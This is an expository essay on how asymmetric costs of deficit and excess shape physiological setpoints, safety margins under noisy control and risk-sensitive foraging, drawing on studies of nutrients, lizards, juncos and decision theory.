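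In 1912, the French chemist Gabriel Bertrand described a general pattern for trace nutrients, now known as Bertrand's rule. An organism fails to thrive without an essential element. As the dose rises, the organism's condition improves, reaches a plateau and then worsens as the element becomes toxic. The plateau corresponds to a range of doses with zero penalty.

The safe range of intake is wider for some nutrients than for others. American guidelines recommend 55 micrograms of selenium a day for adults and set the safe upper limit at 400, about seven times as much. Severe deficiency can cause a fatal disease of the heart muscle, while prolonged excess makes hair and nails fall out and can damage nerves. For vitamin A, which the liver stores, the upper limit is only three to four times the recommended amount.

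Vitamin C comes much closer to a one-sided penalty. Going without it leads within a few months to scurvy, which is fatal if untreated. The kidneys excrete most of a surplus, and the usual consequence of taking several grams is diarrhoea. Other water-soluble vitamins mostly follow the same pattern, although prolonged large doses of vitamin B6 can damage nerves.

### Whether the body's defences match the costs

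If natural selection puts the strongest defences on the more dangerous side of a setpoint, hormonal control should be stronger on that side. Glucose appears to fit this pattern, since glucagon, adrenaline, cortisol and growth hormone all raise it, while insulin is the chief hormone that lowers it. As glucose falls, insulin release drops at about 4.5 mmol/L, glucagon and adrenaline rise at about 3.8, and cortisol rises at about 3.2, shortly before the person feels ill.

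Counting hormones is a crude test, however. Cortisol and growth hormone have many other functions, and insulin works in both directions, since a fall in insulin raises glucose. The kidneys also defend against excess without a hormone, by excreting glucose in the urine when blood glucose exceeds about 10 mmol/L. The extra hormones clearly provide backup. When glucagon fails, adrenaline can largely compensate, but nothing replaces insulin, and people with type 1 diabetes died without it until doctors could inject it.

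Potassium gives some support from the opposite case, in which hormones mainly correct an excess. Insulin moves potassium from the blood into cells within minutes, and aldosterone makes the kidneys excrete it over hours, but no known hormone acts mainly to raise its level in the blood.

Oxygen is a counterexample, because a shortage kills faster than any other deviation in the table, yet the urge to breathe depends mostly on carbon dioxide. Low oxygen has little effect on breathing until its pressure in the arteries falls from 13 to about 8 kilopascals. Swimmers who breathe hard before a dive get rid of carbon dioxide and can pass out underwater without feeling short of air. Relying on carbon dioxide works in ordinary life because it rises whenever oxygen falls. A weak response to a deadly deviation can therefore mean that the body relies on a different signal.

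### The dispute over weight gain

Body fat is the most disputed case. Leptin, a hormone that fat cells release, seems to act mainly as a starvation signal, although when researchers identified it in 1994 it looked like a signal to stop eating once fat has built up. A fall in leptin strongly increases appetite, but obese people often have high leptin already, and injecting more has little effect on their appetite or weight. This suggests that the body defends its fat against loss but does little to resist gain.

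Ravussin, Leibel and Ferrante (2014), in *A missing link in bodyweight homeostasis*, argue that mammals resist both weight loss and weight gain. They attribute the defence against loss to leptin and argue that a separate signal of the overfed state remains to be found. Lund, Lund and colleagues (2020), in *The unidentified hormonal defense against weight gain*, collect the evidence for such a signal. After prolonged overfeeding, two rhesus monkeys ate nothing for up to 35 days. Pairs of identical twins who ate a surplus of 84,000 kilocalories gained about 8 kilograms each, then lost 7 of them within four months of returning to normal life.

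In the clearest recent test, Lund, Ranea-Robles and colleagues (2024, *Protection against overfeeding-induced weight gain is preserved in obesity*) pumped liquid food into the stomachs of lean male mice for 14 days, at 50% above their energy needs. The mice gained about 8 grams, or 28% of their weight. From the fifth day they ate nothing voluntarily, and they returned to their original weight within a week after the overfeeding ended. Mice that were already obese also gained about 8 grams, and returned to their obese weight in six days.

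Leptin alone does not explain this recovery. Its level returned to normal three or four days after the overfeeding stopped, while appetite took about seven. Mice without the hormone FGF21, which had risen almost tenfold in overfed animals, recovered just as well. Mice without the MC4R receptor, part of the brain's appetite circuit, recovered more slowly.

These results rule out a strictly one-sided defence, at least against rapid gain. Slow gain may be different, because Anthony Ferrante thinks that the defence begins only when weight rises quickly and that fat tissue adapts to gradual growth (Columbia University Irving Medical Center, *Study Suggests a Hormone Exists That Promotes Weight Loss*). Ferrante worked on an earlier mouse study, *Evidence for a Non-Leptin System That Defends Against Weight Gain in Overfeeding* (Ravussin, Edwin and colleagues, 2018). His view would fit the way people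 often gain weight in midlife. The 10 kilograms they often gain correspond to an error of only about 0.2% in the energy they eat, according to the 2020 review by Lund and colleagues, and such an error could go unnoticed for decades.

The same review favours a model with two boundaries, in which the body strongly corrects weight below the lower boundary or above the upper one and lets it drift in between. The upper boundary seems to vary greatly from person to person. In a Vermont prison experiment in the 1970s, a few inmates gained weight easily during ten weeks of overfeeding, but most struggled. One proposed reason for the variation is that fat stopped making humans easier prey once they had fire and weapons, so mutations that weakened the correction above the upper boundary could accumulate.

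It remains a matter of judgement whether the body resists weight loss more strongly than weight gain. Eric Ravussin, an obesity researcher (not the Ravussin of the mouse studies), said in an interview with the health company Levels (2026) that humans have a "much stronger defense for caloric restriction" than for excess. But the *International Society of Sports Nutrition position stand* on weight-loss diets reports that the extra slowing of metabolism after weight loss is often modest and largely fades once weight is stable. Hunger may matter more than this slowing. UT Southwestern's *Persistent hunger may be behind weight regain after loss* (2026) describes a study that attributes weight regain to hunger.

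A fair comparison would push matched animals equally far in each direction at the same speed. This would be hard to do, and the reason is relevant to the penalty itself. A 29-gram mouse can gain 8 grams and recover within a week, but many laboratories would have to kill a mouse for its welfare before it lost that much, because their rules limit weight loss to about a fifth of body weight.

### Excess that only seems wasteful

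Too little vitamin C can kill, while too much is mostly just wasted. Too little glucose can also kill, but too much is harmful if it lasts for years. A day at 15 mmol/L barely changes the chance of surviving that day, so a daily survival penalty would treat it as almost harmless, but years of such days can cause blindness and kidney failure.

One can account for delayed harm by multiplying each later penalty by the chance that the animal will live to suffer it, then adding the results to the penalty for the day that caused the harm. In the model by Jiang and colleagues, a fly that keeps a full reserve has about a 36% chance of living another 50 days, while one that stays at half its reserve has about 1 chance in 2,000. Harm that arrives 50 days from now should matter for the first fly and hardly at all for the second. The penalty for excess therefore depends on how dangerous the animal's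 life is. An excess whose harm takes years to appear carries a small penalty where life is short, but the same excess can carry a large one for a person who expects to reach 80.

A penalty based only on survival also leaves out reproduction, which matters just as much to natural selection. Suppose an animal breeds once, at the end of the period, and the excess with a 0.99 chance of survival also reduces its number of offspring by 20%. A penalty based on expected offspring is −ln(0.99 × 0.80), or about 0.233. If the deficit with a 0.90 chance of survival leaves fertility unchanged, its penalty is still 0.105, so the excess is now worse. Excess vitamin A can have this kind of effect, because a daily dose that does a pregnant woman no noticeable harm can cause birth defects in her child. Deficits can also reduce reproduction before they threaten survival. Women who become very lean, for example,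 often stop ovulating well before they are in danger of starving. Counting offspring can therefore raise the penalty on either side.

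## Where to aim when the level cannot be held exactly

No animal holds a level exactly, because meals vary in size, the weather changes, and the body detects its own state with some error. An animal can choose the average level it aims for, but its actual level on a given day varies around that average by chance.

Suppose the woman whose setpoint is 40 litres always ends up a litre above or a litre below the level she aims for, with equal probability. Her penalty is 3 per litre of deficit and 1 per litre of excess. If she aims for 40 litres, her penalty is either 3 or 1, which averages 2. If she aims for 41, she ends up either at the setpoint or 2 litres over it, so her penalty is either 0 or 2, which averages 1. She should therefore aim for 41 litres, even though 40 is the best level to be at.

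Let the margin μ be the aim level minus the setpoint, and let ε be a random error with mean zero and standard deviation σ (a measure of its typical size). The agent ends up at x = μ + ε, and the best margin minimizes the average of D(μ + ε).

Under the squared penalty this average is μ² + σ², so the best margin is zero. Zero is also best for any other symmetric penalty that curves upwards, provided the errors are symmetric too. Margins of +μ and −μ then have the same average penalty, and because the penalty curves upwards, a margin of zero, halfway between them, is at least as good as either.

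The setpoint may not be the best aim if the penalty does not curve upward. If the woman's penalty were the square root of her distance from the setpoint, aiming for 40 litres would always give a penalty of 1, while aiming for 41 would give 0 or 1.41, an average of 0.71. This exception depends on the unusual coin-toss errors. With normal errors, the setpoint is the best aim under any symmetric penalty that rises with distance.

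### The best margin for three penalties

Forecasters face the same problem when forecasting too low does more damage than forecasting too high. Christoffersen and Diebold (1997), in *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, showed that the best forecast is deliberately biased, and calculated the bias for losses with unequal slopes and for the linex loss. This bias corresponds to the margin here.

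Take unequal slopes first, with a penalty of a per unit of deficit and b per unit of excess. Raising the aim slightly saves a per unit whenever the agent would have ended in deficit, and costs b per unit whenever it would have ended in excess. At the best aim the two effects balance:

a × P(deficit) = b × P(excess)

P(deficit) = b/(a + b)

If the penalty per unit of deficit is nine times the penalty per unit of excess, the agent should aim far enough above the setpoint to end in deficit only one time in ten. With normally distributed errors of standard deviation σ, that means aiming 1.28σ above it. When the penalty per unit of excess, b, is 1, this margin reduces the average penalty to 1.75σ, compared with 3.99σ for aiming at the setpoint itself.

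This is the solution to the newsvendor problem in operations research. A newsvendor buys papers for 10 cents and sells them for a dollar, but has to order them before knowing the day's demand. The vendor loses 10 cents on each unsold copy and 90 cents of profit on each missed sale, so should accept a 10% chance of running out. If demand averages 100 copies with a standard deviation of 20, the best order is about 126. The economist Francis Edgeworth studied a version of the problem in 1888, when he asked how much cash a bank should hold against unpredictable withdrawals.

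With penalties of ax² below the setpoint and bx² above it, the size of each deviation matters as well as its direction. The best aim now satisfies

a × average deficit = b × average excess

where each average counts outcomes on the other side as zero. At 9 to 1 the margin is about 0.86σ, and the agent ends in deficit about 19% of the time. The margin is smaller than with unequal slopes because a larger one would produce more big excesses, which squaring penalizes heavily.

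For the linex loss k(eᶜˣ − cx − 1) and normal errors, the average penalty is

k(e^(cμ + c²σ²/2) − cμ − 1)

The slope of the expected penalty is zero when the exponent is zero, so the best margin is μ = −cσ²/2, which is positive when deficit is more dangerous than excess.

| Standard deviation of errors (σ) | Slopes 9 to 1 | Quadratic weights 9 to 1 | Linex with c = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.125 |
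| 1 | 1.28 | 0.86 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.56 | 1.72 | 2 |

Deficit has the larger penalty in all three columns. If excess had the larger penalty by the same amount, the margins would be the same size but negative.

A similar formula covers any smooth penalty when errors are small. At the best aim, the average slope of the penalty is zero. Near the setpoint the slope is roughly D″(0)x + ½D‴(0)x². The average of x is μ, and the average of x² is close to σ², so

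μ ≈ −D‴(0)σ² / 2D″(0)

The second derivative D″(0) measures how sharply the penalty curves at the setpoint, and the third derivative D‴(0) measures how that curvature changes across it. The formula is exact for the linex loss with normal errors.

The formula does not apply to penalties with unequal slopes or unequal quadratic weights, because they have no third derivative at the setpoint. Their margins are proportional to σ, whereas the margin for a smooth penalty is proportional to σ². Halving the errors should therefore halve the margin for these penalties but cut it to about a quarter for a smooth one, so an observer can learn about the penalty's shape near the setpoint from how the margin changes.

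### Why a lizard might prefer to be too cool

Ectotherms, or cold-blooded animals, control their temperature largely by moving between warm and cool places. Martin and Huey (2008), in *Why “Suboptimal” Is Optimal*, argued that they should prefer a temperature below the one at which their fitness is highest, because fitness falls faster above that peak than below it and no ectotherm regulates its temperature perfectly. Excess does more harm than deficit here, so the margin should be negative. Biologists had long assumed that ectotherms prefer the peak temperature itself.

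Their model multiplies the fitness at each temperature by the share of time the animal spends there, and finds the average temperature that gives the highest total. In one example, fitness peaks at 40°C but the best average is 38.3°C. Aiming 1.7°C below the peak instead of at it raises total fitness by more than 9%. This gap is larger when the fitness curve is more lopsided or narrower, or when body temperature varies more. Including lethal temperatures, which the model leaves out, would make the gap larger still.

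Nobody had measured how a lizard's fitness depends on temperature, so Martin and Huey used sprint speed instead. Of 63 species, 48 preferred a temperature below the one at which they ran fastest, and the average gap was 1.8°C. The desert iguana, for example, runs fastest at 41.1°C and prefers 38.5°C. The gap tended to be larger in species with more lopsided speed curves (a correlation of 0.48) and smaller in species with broader ones (−0.51). Both patterns remained after Martin and Huey allowed for shared ancestry.

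The first of these correlations is weaker evidence than it looks, because Martin and Huey calculated both the gap and the lopsidedness from the temperature of fastest running. Overestimating that temperature would inflate both, so measurement error alone could produce a positive correlation. They acknowledged that dim light and hunger in the laboratory might make lizards choose lower temperatures, although laboratory preferences were no lower on average than field temperatures in the 32 species they could compare.

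The assumption of symmetric errors has held up reasonably well. If lizards were often much too cool but seldom much too hot, they would need a smaller margin. In *Body temperature distributions of active diurnal lizards in three deserts*, Huey and Pianka (2017) analysed the temperatures of 9,023 lizards from 45 species. The temperature distributions of many species had a longer tail on the cool side, but the mean was never more than 1°C below the median.

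A more serious difficulty is knowing where fitness peaks. Martin and Huey also listed seven invertebrates, most of which preferred temperatures below the one at which their populations grew fastest. Some of the gaps seem too large for errors alone to explain. One flour beetle prefers about 28°C but multiplies fastest at 35°C, and a Hawaiian strain of the nematode worm *C. elegans* prefers about 17°C but multiplies fastest at about 24°C.

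In *Does thermoregulatory behavior maximize reproductive fitness of natural isolates of Caenorhabditis elegans?*, Anderson, Albergotti and colleagues (2011), including Huey, later studied the Hawaiian strain in more detail and found that its preferences matched the temperatures at which a worm has the most offspring over its lifetime. The preferences of two Californian strains instead matched the temperatures at which the population grows fastest, which depends on how early the offspring arrive as well as how many there are. If lifetime offspring is what matters for the Hawaiian worms, they may be aiming close to a peak, with little or no margin.

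Resting energy use raises the same problem. Gvoždík and Kristín, in *Economic thermoregulatory response explains mismatch between thermal physiology and behaviour in newts*, measured how much more oxygen alpine newts could use while digesting than at rest. This capacity kept rising up to 25°C, the highest temperature tested, but the newts preferred cooler water. Warming from 20 to 25°C raised their maximum oxygen use by 42% and their resting use by 71%. On this account, the newts prefer cooler water because it saves energy, so 25°C is not their best temperature.

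The result can also depend on which ability a researcher measures. According to *Co-occurring Agamid Lizards Vary in Thermal Vulnerability Despite Similar Climatic Exposure*, two species prefer temperatures well below the best for sprinting but close to the best for biting. Other animals contradict the prediction. In *Thermophysiology and Locomotor Performance of the Andean Lizard Phymaturus williamsi*, a study of 16 lizards, the preferred temperature was above the best for running. In *Thermal Preference of Juvenile Dover Sole (Solea solea)*, the fish at first chose water warmer than the temperature at which they grow fastest.

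The idea is more convincing where an animal cannot escape quickly. Hui, Crickenberger and colleagues (2022), in *Why are ‘suboptimal’ temperatures preferred in a tropical intertidal ectotherm?*, studied slow-moving snails on tropical shores, where a poor choice of resting place can be fatal. The snails sought temperatures 7 to 14°C below their thermal maxima for heart rate and movement. In simulations, a snail had to consider temperatures over at least five hours to avoid underestimating how much its body temperature would vary.

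Hibernating mammals are the opposite case. *Energy conservation in hibernating endotherms* describes a model in which energy use is lowest at one air temperature. If the shelter's temperature varies, the animal saves energy by choosing a site that is warmer on average than that temperature, and the best site gets warmer as the variation increases.

### The cliff-edge effect

The same reasoning applies to traits that an animal cannot adjust. Genes may set the average size of a body part, while chance events during development make it larger or smaller in each individual. If fitness falls steeply on one side of the best size, natural selection should favour genes that set the average on the other side. Biologists call this the cliff-edge effect, and the idea goes back to a 1968 paper by M. D. Mountford on litter size.

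Vercken, Wellenreuther and colleagues (2012), in *Don't Fall Off the Adaptation Cliff*, built a general model in which the genes with the highest average fitness across all the individuals they produce displace their rivals. One of their examples is a damselfly whose males have a dark patch on each wing. A larger patch attracts more females but makes birds more likely to eat the male. Fitness peaks at a patch length of 17.5 millimetres and falls faster above that length than below it, and the best aim in the model is 16.9 millimetres.

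In guinea pigs, fitness is about equal for litters of two and three, and it falls faster below two than above three. In the model by Vercken and colleagues, the best litter size to aim for is 3.05. Mountford had placed the steeper fall among large litters. The difference may come from the death rate of mothers, for which Vercken and colleagues had no data and assumed a simple formula. Because fitness is about equal at two and three, the best aim first moves towards the steeper fall as errors grow from a low level, and only later moves away from it.

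The model's predictions differed from the observed distributions by less than 3.5% for guinea pigs and less than 17% for damselflies. Vercken and colleagues chose the size of the errors to give the best match, so these results are weaker evidence for the model than they appear. Their third example, the human lung, is weaker still. When an airway forks, the most efficient ratio of branch size to parent size is 0.79, but the average in real lungs is about 0.85. Vercken and colleagues reproduced this single number by setting σ to 0.2. On an ordinary bell curve, more than a fifth of people would then have airways that widen at every fork.

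### Better control, smaller margin

A margin that exists to absorb errors should shrink as control improves. *The role of feedback for sensorimotor decisions under risk* points out that a skilled footballer can aim a penalty kick close to the goalpost, while a beginner should aim further inside it.

Laboratory versions of this task have an advantage over studies of animals because the experimenter sets the penalties. Participants typically have to touch a screen quickly, winning points for hitting one circle and losing points for hitting another that overlaps it. In *Compensation for Changing Motor Uncertainty*, people aimed off the target's centre, away from the penalty circle. *Risky visuomotor choices during rapid reaching in childhood* compared adults' aims with the best aims for people of their precision. The line relating the two had a slope of 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect match,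 but the best aims accounted for only about half of the variation in the adults' aims.

These results suggest that people allow for their own errors, but not necessarily that they know the distribution of those errors well. *Testing Whether Humans Have an Accurate Model of Their Own Motor Uncertainty* cautions that earlier experiments of this kind were not particularly sensitive to what people know about that distribution.

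The evidence from animals is thinner. Martin and Huey predicted that species with more variable temperatures should have larger margins, but did not test this across their lizards. The newts provide a rough test, because they kept their temperature within a range about 3°C narrower after a meal than when hungry. If they had been leaving a margin for overheating, their average temperature should have risen as the range narrowed, but it did not detectably change. This is only weak evidence against a margin, because digestion may also change which temperature is best.

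An agent does best if it adjusts its margin as conditions change. Christoffersen and Diebold showed that a fixed bias suited to average conditions can be worse than no bias in calm ones. Suppose the penalty is e⁻ˣ + x − 1 and σ is usually 1, so the agent always keeps a margin of 0.5. When σ falls to 0.5, its average penalty is 0.187, compared with 0.133 if it aimed for the setpoint and 0.125 if it used the best margin, which is also 0.125. When σ rises to 2, the average penalty is 3.98 with the fixed margin, 2 with the best margin and 6.39 with none.

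### A fixed margin and a raised setpoint

An agent with a setpoint of 0 that always aims for 0.5 looks much like an agent with a setpoint of 0.5. Both have the same average level, and neither changes it when errors shrink. But if they could hold a level exactly, the first would be better off at 0 and the second at 0.5.

An observer can distinguish these cases, and a margin that adjusts, by combining three measurements:

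| | Average level when errors shrink | Choice between guaranteed levels | Level with the lowest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustable margin | Moves towards 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed margin | Stays at 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Raised setpoint | Stays at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first measurement requires changing only the errors, because food alone can also shift the aim. In *Impact of food availability on the thermal performance curves*, poorly fed male green lizards preferred lower temperatures than well-fed ones, although the temperature at which they performed best did not differ significantly. The agent also needs time to notice that its control has improved. A margin set by natural selection might not change within a lifetime, in which case the observer would have to compare populations that have long lived with different amounts of variation.

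The choice test assumes that the agent picks whichever guaranteed level has the lower penalty, rather than following a habit. The last measurement avoids this assumption by holding the level steady and recording the harm at each value, but its result can differ from that of the choice test. Natural selection might build a margin into the drive itself, so that a desert iguana is most comfortable at 38.5°C even though it runs fastest at 41.1°C. It would then choose 38.5°C even with no risk of error, and this setpoint of its drive would already include a margin of −2.6°C relative to the best temperature for running.

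## How asymmetric penalties change the taste for risk

An animal's choice between guaranteed levels depends only on which level has the lower penalty. Its choice between gambles also depends on how fast the penalty rises on each side of the setpoint and what happens at the lethal limits.

Under the squared penalty, an agent prefers a guaranteed outcome to a gamble with the same average, because the gamble's average penalty is higher by its variance. More generally, Jensen's inequality implies that if a penalty curves upwards, the average penalty of a gamble is never lower than the penalty of its average outcome.

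Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that learned this preference by trial. On each trial, the agent chose whether to stay in its compartment or cross to the other. Both compartments supplied, on average, just enough energy to replace what the agent used, but the supply varied more in one of them. The agent started at its setpoint and came to prefer the steadier compartment. Keramati and Gutkin explain that frequent small deviations are better than rare drastic ones, which might threaten the agent's life. However, their drive function contains no lethal limit, so the preference comes from the function's curvature alone. The function is also symmetric, so a surplus is as bad for this agent as an equally large shortage.

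### Rare gains and rare losses

An asymmetric penalty removes that equality. Suppose an agent at its setpoint must choose between two gambles. Gamble A has a 1/4 chance of +3 and a 3/4 chance of −1. Gamble B is its mirror image, with a 1/4 chance of −3 and a 3/4 chance of +1. Both have mean 0 and variance 3, but they differ in skew because the rare large outcome is a gain in A and a loss in B.

| Penalty | Average penalty of A | Average penalty of B |
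|---|---|---|
| Square, x² | 3 | 3 |
| 4x² below the setpoint, x² above | 5.25 | 9.75 |
| One-sided, x² below, 0 above | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| Linex, e⁻ˣ + x − 1 | 1.05 | 4.30 |
| Slopes of 4 below, 1 above | 3.75 | 3.75 |

Under the squared penalty, the agent is indifferent between A and B. With a deficit weight of 4 and an excess weight of 1, it prefers A, because the large deficit in B alone adds 9 to the average penalty. Swapping the weights would swap the two scores. A lizard in danger of overheating should therefore prefer a small chance of becoming much too cool to a small chance of becoming much too hot, even if it is then usually slightly too warm.

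For a smooth penalty and a small gamble with an average of zero, the average penalty at the setpoint is roughly

½D″(0) × variance + ⅙D‴(0) × average cubed outcome

The average cubed outcome is 6 for A and −6 for B. When deficit is more dangerous than excess, D‴(0) is typically negative, so A has the lower penalty. Economists call the corresponding preference about money prudence, or aversion to downside risk.

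The last row of the table shows that an asymmetric penalty does not always create a preference for skew. A fair gamble gains as much on average as it loses, and in both A and B that amount is 0.75. With straight-line penalties, the average penalty at the setpoint depends only on this amount, so it is 0.75 × (4 + 1) for both gambles. The averages differ if the agent keeps a margin above the setpoint. With a margin of one unit, the agent's penalty is 1 before the gamble, and the average penalty stays at 1 under A but rises to 3.5 under B.

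With unequal quadratic weights, an agent's preference between A and B depends on whether either gamble can take it across the setpoint. An agent 5 units short stays in deficit whatever the outcome. Each gamble adds 12 to its average penalty, four times the gamble's variance, so the agent is indifferent between them. Under the linex penalty, it would prefer A at any starting level.

### Small stakes and free gambles

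Small gambles carry a larger average penalty when the penalty function has a kink at the setpoint than when it is smooth. Suppose an agent at its setpoint faces an even chance of gaining or losing an amount h. Its average penalty is h² under the squared penalty, and 2h under a penalty with slopes of 3 below the setpoint and 1 above. When h is 1, these averages are 1 and 2. When h is 0.1, they are 0.01 and 0.2, so the average penalty is twenty times as large with the kink. Reducing the stake therefore makes the gamble negligible much sooner under the squared penalty.

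This effect comes from the kink and does not require asymmetry. A penalty of 2 per unit on both sides gives the same average, 2h. The effect occurs only with gambles that can cross the setpoint. An agent 5 units short with a straight-line penalty is indifferent to a fair gamble of 1 unit, because the increase in penalty from losing equals the reduction from winning.

If the penalty applies only to deficit, an agent with a large enough surplus can gamble without risking a penalty. With a surplus of 3, it can take either A or B without ever falling below the setpoint. With a surplus of 1, A is still safe, but B has a 1/4 chance of leaving the agent 2 units short, for an average penalty of 1 if the penalty is the square of the deficit. An agent with a surplus also has no reason to seek out gambles, since further gains don't reduce its penalty. And a gamble that is safe today can leave too small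 a surplus to make tomorrow's gamble safe. If the penalty applies only to excess, an agent below its setpoint can gamble without risking a penalty as long as no possible gain would carry it above the setpoint.

### The likeness to loss aversion

In Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, loss aversion is the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, often about twice as heavily. Many people refuse a coin toss that would win them $110 or lose them $100. They behave like an agent with a kinked penalty, because even a small stake puts them off.

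The resemblance to loss aversion does not hold above the setpoint. A person who counts losses double should accept an even chance of winning $3 or losing $1, because 3 is more than twice 1. An agent at its setpoint, with penalty slopes of 2 below and 1 above, should refuse an even chance of gaining 3 units or losing 1, because the gain has a penalty of 3, the loss has a penalty of 2, and staying put has none. The choices differ because more money is normally welcome, while any water gained at the setpoint is excess. Loss aversion is closer to the behavior of an agent in deficit, which still benefits from a gain.

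Yoshida and colleagues argue that homeostatic agents are both risk-averse and loss-averse, in a way compatible with prospect theory. This is only loosely true. Under the squared penalty, the woman at −3 litres gets a reward of 5 for gaining a litre and −7 for losing one. For a tenth of a litre, the figures are 0.59 and −0.61, so the difference almost vanishes. In prospect theory, even small losses weigh more than equal gains, because the value function has a kink at the person's reference point. That reference point is often what the person already has, whereas the setpoint stays where it is even after she has spent an hour at −3 litres.

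Prospect theory also predicts that people will often gamble to avoid a sure loss. An agent with a squared penalty takes the sure loss instead. If it starts at the setpoint, a sure loss of 2 has a penalty of 4, while an even chance of losing 4 or nothing has an average penalty of 8. Penalizing deficit more than excess strengthens this preference, as long as the penalty still curves upwards.

### When the safe choice is fatal

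A penalty that represents the chance of dying cannot curve upwards forever, because death caps it. If the woman dies at 6 litres below her setpoint, she is no worse off at 8.

Suppose an animal needs 10 units of food by dusk to survive the night. It can take a sure 9, or an even chance of 6 or 12, which also averages 9. The sure option kills it, while the gamble gives it a 50% chance of living, so it should gamble. If it minimized squared deviation from 10, it would choose the sure 9 and die, because the sure 9 has a penalty of 1 and the gamble has an average penalty of 10. If the animal needed only 8 units and had the same two options, the sure 9 would be enough and the gamble would still have a 50% chance of killing it, so it should take the sure 9.

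The same reasoning applies to a lethal excess. A lizard that will certainly overheat where it stands should run for shade it may not find, even if running makes it hotter.

In 1981 the biologist David Stephens turned this idea into the energy-budget rule. An animal choosing between food sources with the same average should prefer the steadier one if it expects to meet its needs, and the more variable one if it expects to fall short. Bateson (1997) calls this the most intuitively appealing and most often tested prediction of this branch of foraging theory.

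Lim, Wittek and Parkinson (2015), in *On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity*, set out the derivation. A small bird ends the day with a normally distributed amount of energy, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and it survives the night if the amount exceeds R. Its chance of survival is

P(survival) = 1 − Φ((R − μ)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. When μ is less than R, increasing σ raises this chance. When μ is greater than R, increasing σ lowers it. With R = 10 and μ = 9, raising σ from 1 to 3 improves the bird's chance from 16% to 37%. With μ = 11, the same change cuts it from 84% to 63%.

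If the bird's expected total is below R, gambling never raises its chance of survival above 50%. *Risky Theories* (Kacelnik and Bateson, 1996) recounts an early criticism that such gambling must therefore be very rare, since it requires the animal to be more likely than not to die that day. The criticism assumes that a single choice commits the bird until dusk. Gambling is much less dangerous if the bird can choose again after each meal, because it can gamble until a lucky run puts it back on course and then switch to the steady source.

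Other changes to the model can reverse the prediction. Some animals, such as shrews, can starve while foraging as well as overnight. If starving while foraging is the only danger and the animal gains energy on average, it should always avoid risk. Houston and McNamara found that when both dangers exist, an animal should gamble only near dusk, and only if its energy reserves are below the level it needs for the night.

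Reproduction can make gambling worthwhile even when survival is secure. Houston and Rosenström (2023), in *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging*, give an example in which survival is worth 5 and breeding adds 2. The animal needs 10 units of food to survive and 14 to breed as well. A certain 12 units is worth 5. An even chance of 10 or 14 is worth 6 on average, but an even chance of 8 or 16 is worth only 3.5, because the animal dies if it gets 8. So the animal should prefer the moderate gamble to both the certain 12 and the larger gamble. Rufous hummingbirds have shown a preference for intermediate variability.

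### The junco experiments

Thomas Caraco and colleagues reported the first direct test in 1980. They found that individual yellow-eyed juncos, small American songbirds, preferred a constant reward when they could expect enough food for the day and a variable one when they could not.

Caraco (1981), in *Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos (Junco hyemalis)*, extended the test to a related species. He kept four birds in separate aviaries at 10°C with ten hours of light. A 19-gram junco needed 765 millet seeds a day to hold its weight and ate 163 of them in the first 90 minutes, which left 602 to find. Caraco then removed the food for some hours and afterwards fed the bird at a fixed rate:

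| Energy budget | Hours without food | Seeds per hour afterwards | Seeds by dusk at that rate | Seeds needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1 | 120 | 900 | 602 |
| Balanced | 2 | 90 | 585 | 602 |
| Negative | 4 | 60 | 270 | 602 |

In each experiment, one feeding station always gave the same number of seeds, for example 2. The other gave the same average but varied between two numbers, such as 0 and 4, with equal chance. The bird first made 24 visits with only one station available at a time, to learn what each offered, and then chose freely 25 times. Caraco counted 18 or more choices of one station as a preference.

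| Energy budget | Experiments | Preferred constant reward | No preference | Preferred variable reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 34 | 26 | 6 | 2 |
| Balanced | 30 | 11 | 16 | 3 |
| Negative | 20 | 0 | 1 | 19 |

This looks like strong support for the rule, but the 84 experiments used only four birds, so they are not 84 independent pieces of evidence. Caraco used symmetric gambles to ensure that any preference would reflect variance, so the experiments did not test the effect of skew.

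A larger problem with the negative budget is that gambling could not have saved the juncos. After four hours without food, a bird that won every gamble between 0 and 4 seeds would have received about 540 seeds by dusk at the normal rate of visits, still short of the 602 it needed. Even that total was out of reach. Kacelnik and Bateson point out that in Caraco's early experiments the wait after each reward was proportional to its size, which kept the rate of intake constant. The juncos may still have been following a habit that helps in the wild. The varying waits also mean that they may have been responding to differences in delay as well as in the amount of food.

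Caraco and colleagues dealt with this problem in 1990 by changing the temperature instead of the feeding schedule. Yellow-eyed juncos chose between a constant 4 seeds and an even chance of 1 or 7. On average, they chose the variable option 60% of the time at 1°C, when they needed more energy, and 37% of the time at 19°C. The change was in the predicted direction but much smaller than the near-complete reversal in 1981.

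Kacelnik and Bateson also doubt that the birds knew what they were choosing between. An animal needs about 96 experiences of a 50–50 gamble to estimate its odds to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. The juncos in the 1990 experiment had 8 forced experiences of the variable option each day, or 24 over the three days, plus any from their free choices. Many behaved similarly on all three days, which suggests their preferences had settled after only 8 forced experiences.

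### Does the rule hold more widely?

Kacelnik and Bateson reviewed 59 papers on 28 species, from bumblebees to rhesus monkeys. Nineteen of the studies manipulated the animals' energy budgets and varied the amount of food. Fourteen of these found at least some shift towards risk when budgets fell, but only eight found a full switch between avoiding and preferring it. Kacelnik and Bateson suspected that the effect was rarer than these figures suggest, because studies that find no effect are harder to publish.

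Smaller bird species were more likely to switch their preference for risk when their energy budgets changed. This makes sense if the danger is starving overnight, since a pigeon can live for a long time at 80% of its normal weight, while a junco has little weight to spare. But body size may not be the reason, because the experiments that varied the delay to food, which seldom produced a switch, all used larger birds.

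Kacelnik and El Mouden revisited the question in 2013 and concluded that support for the rule was weak. They examined 35 studies that had manipulated energy budgets, and by Lim and colleagues' count, only 10 supported the rule. Failures to support it had also become more common over time.

Lim and colleagues defend a more gradual version of the rule, in which an animal should care about variability only when it appreciably affects survival. With a need of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, choosing the variable option lowers a bird's chance of survival by 37 percentage points if its expected total is 11, but by only about 0.1 if its expected total is 19. Selection against the variable option would be very weak in the second case, so a failure to avoid risk there does not refute the rule. They cite as evidence hummingbirds that avoided risk more strongly as their expected reserves approached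 the survival threshold, and starlings that did so as the temperature fell.

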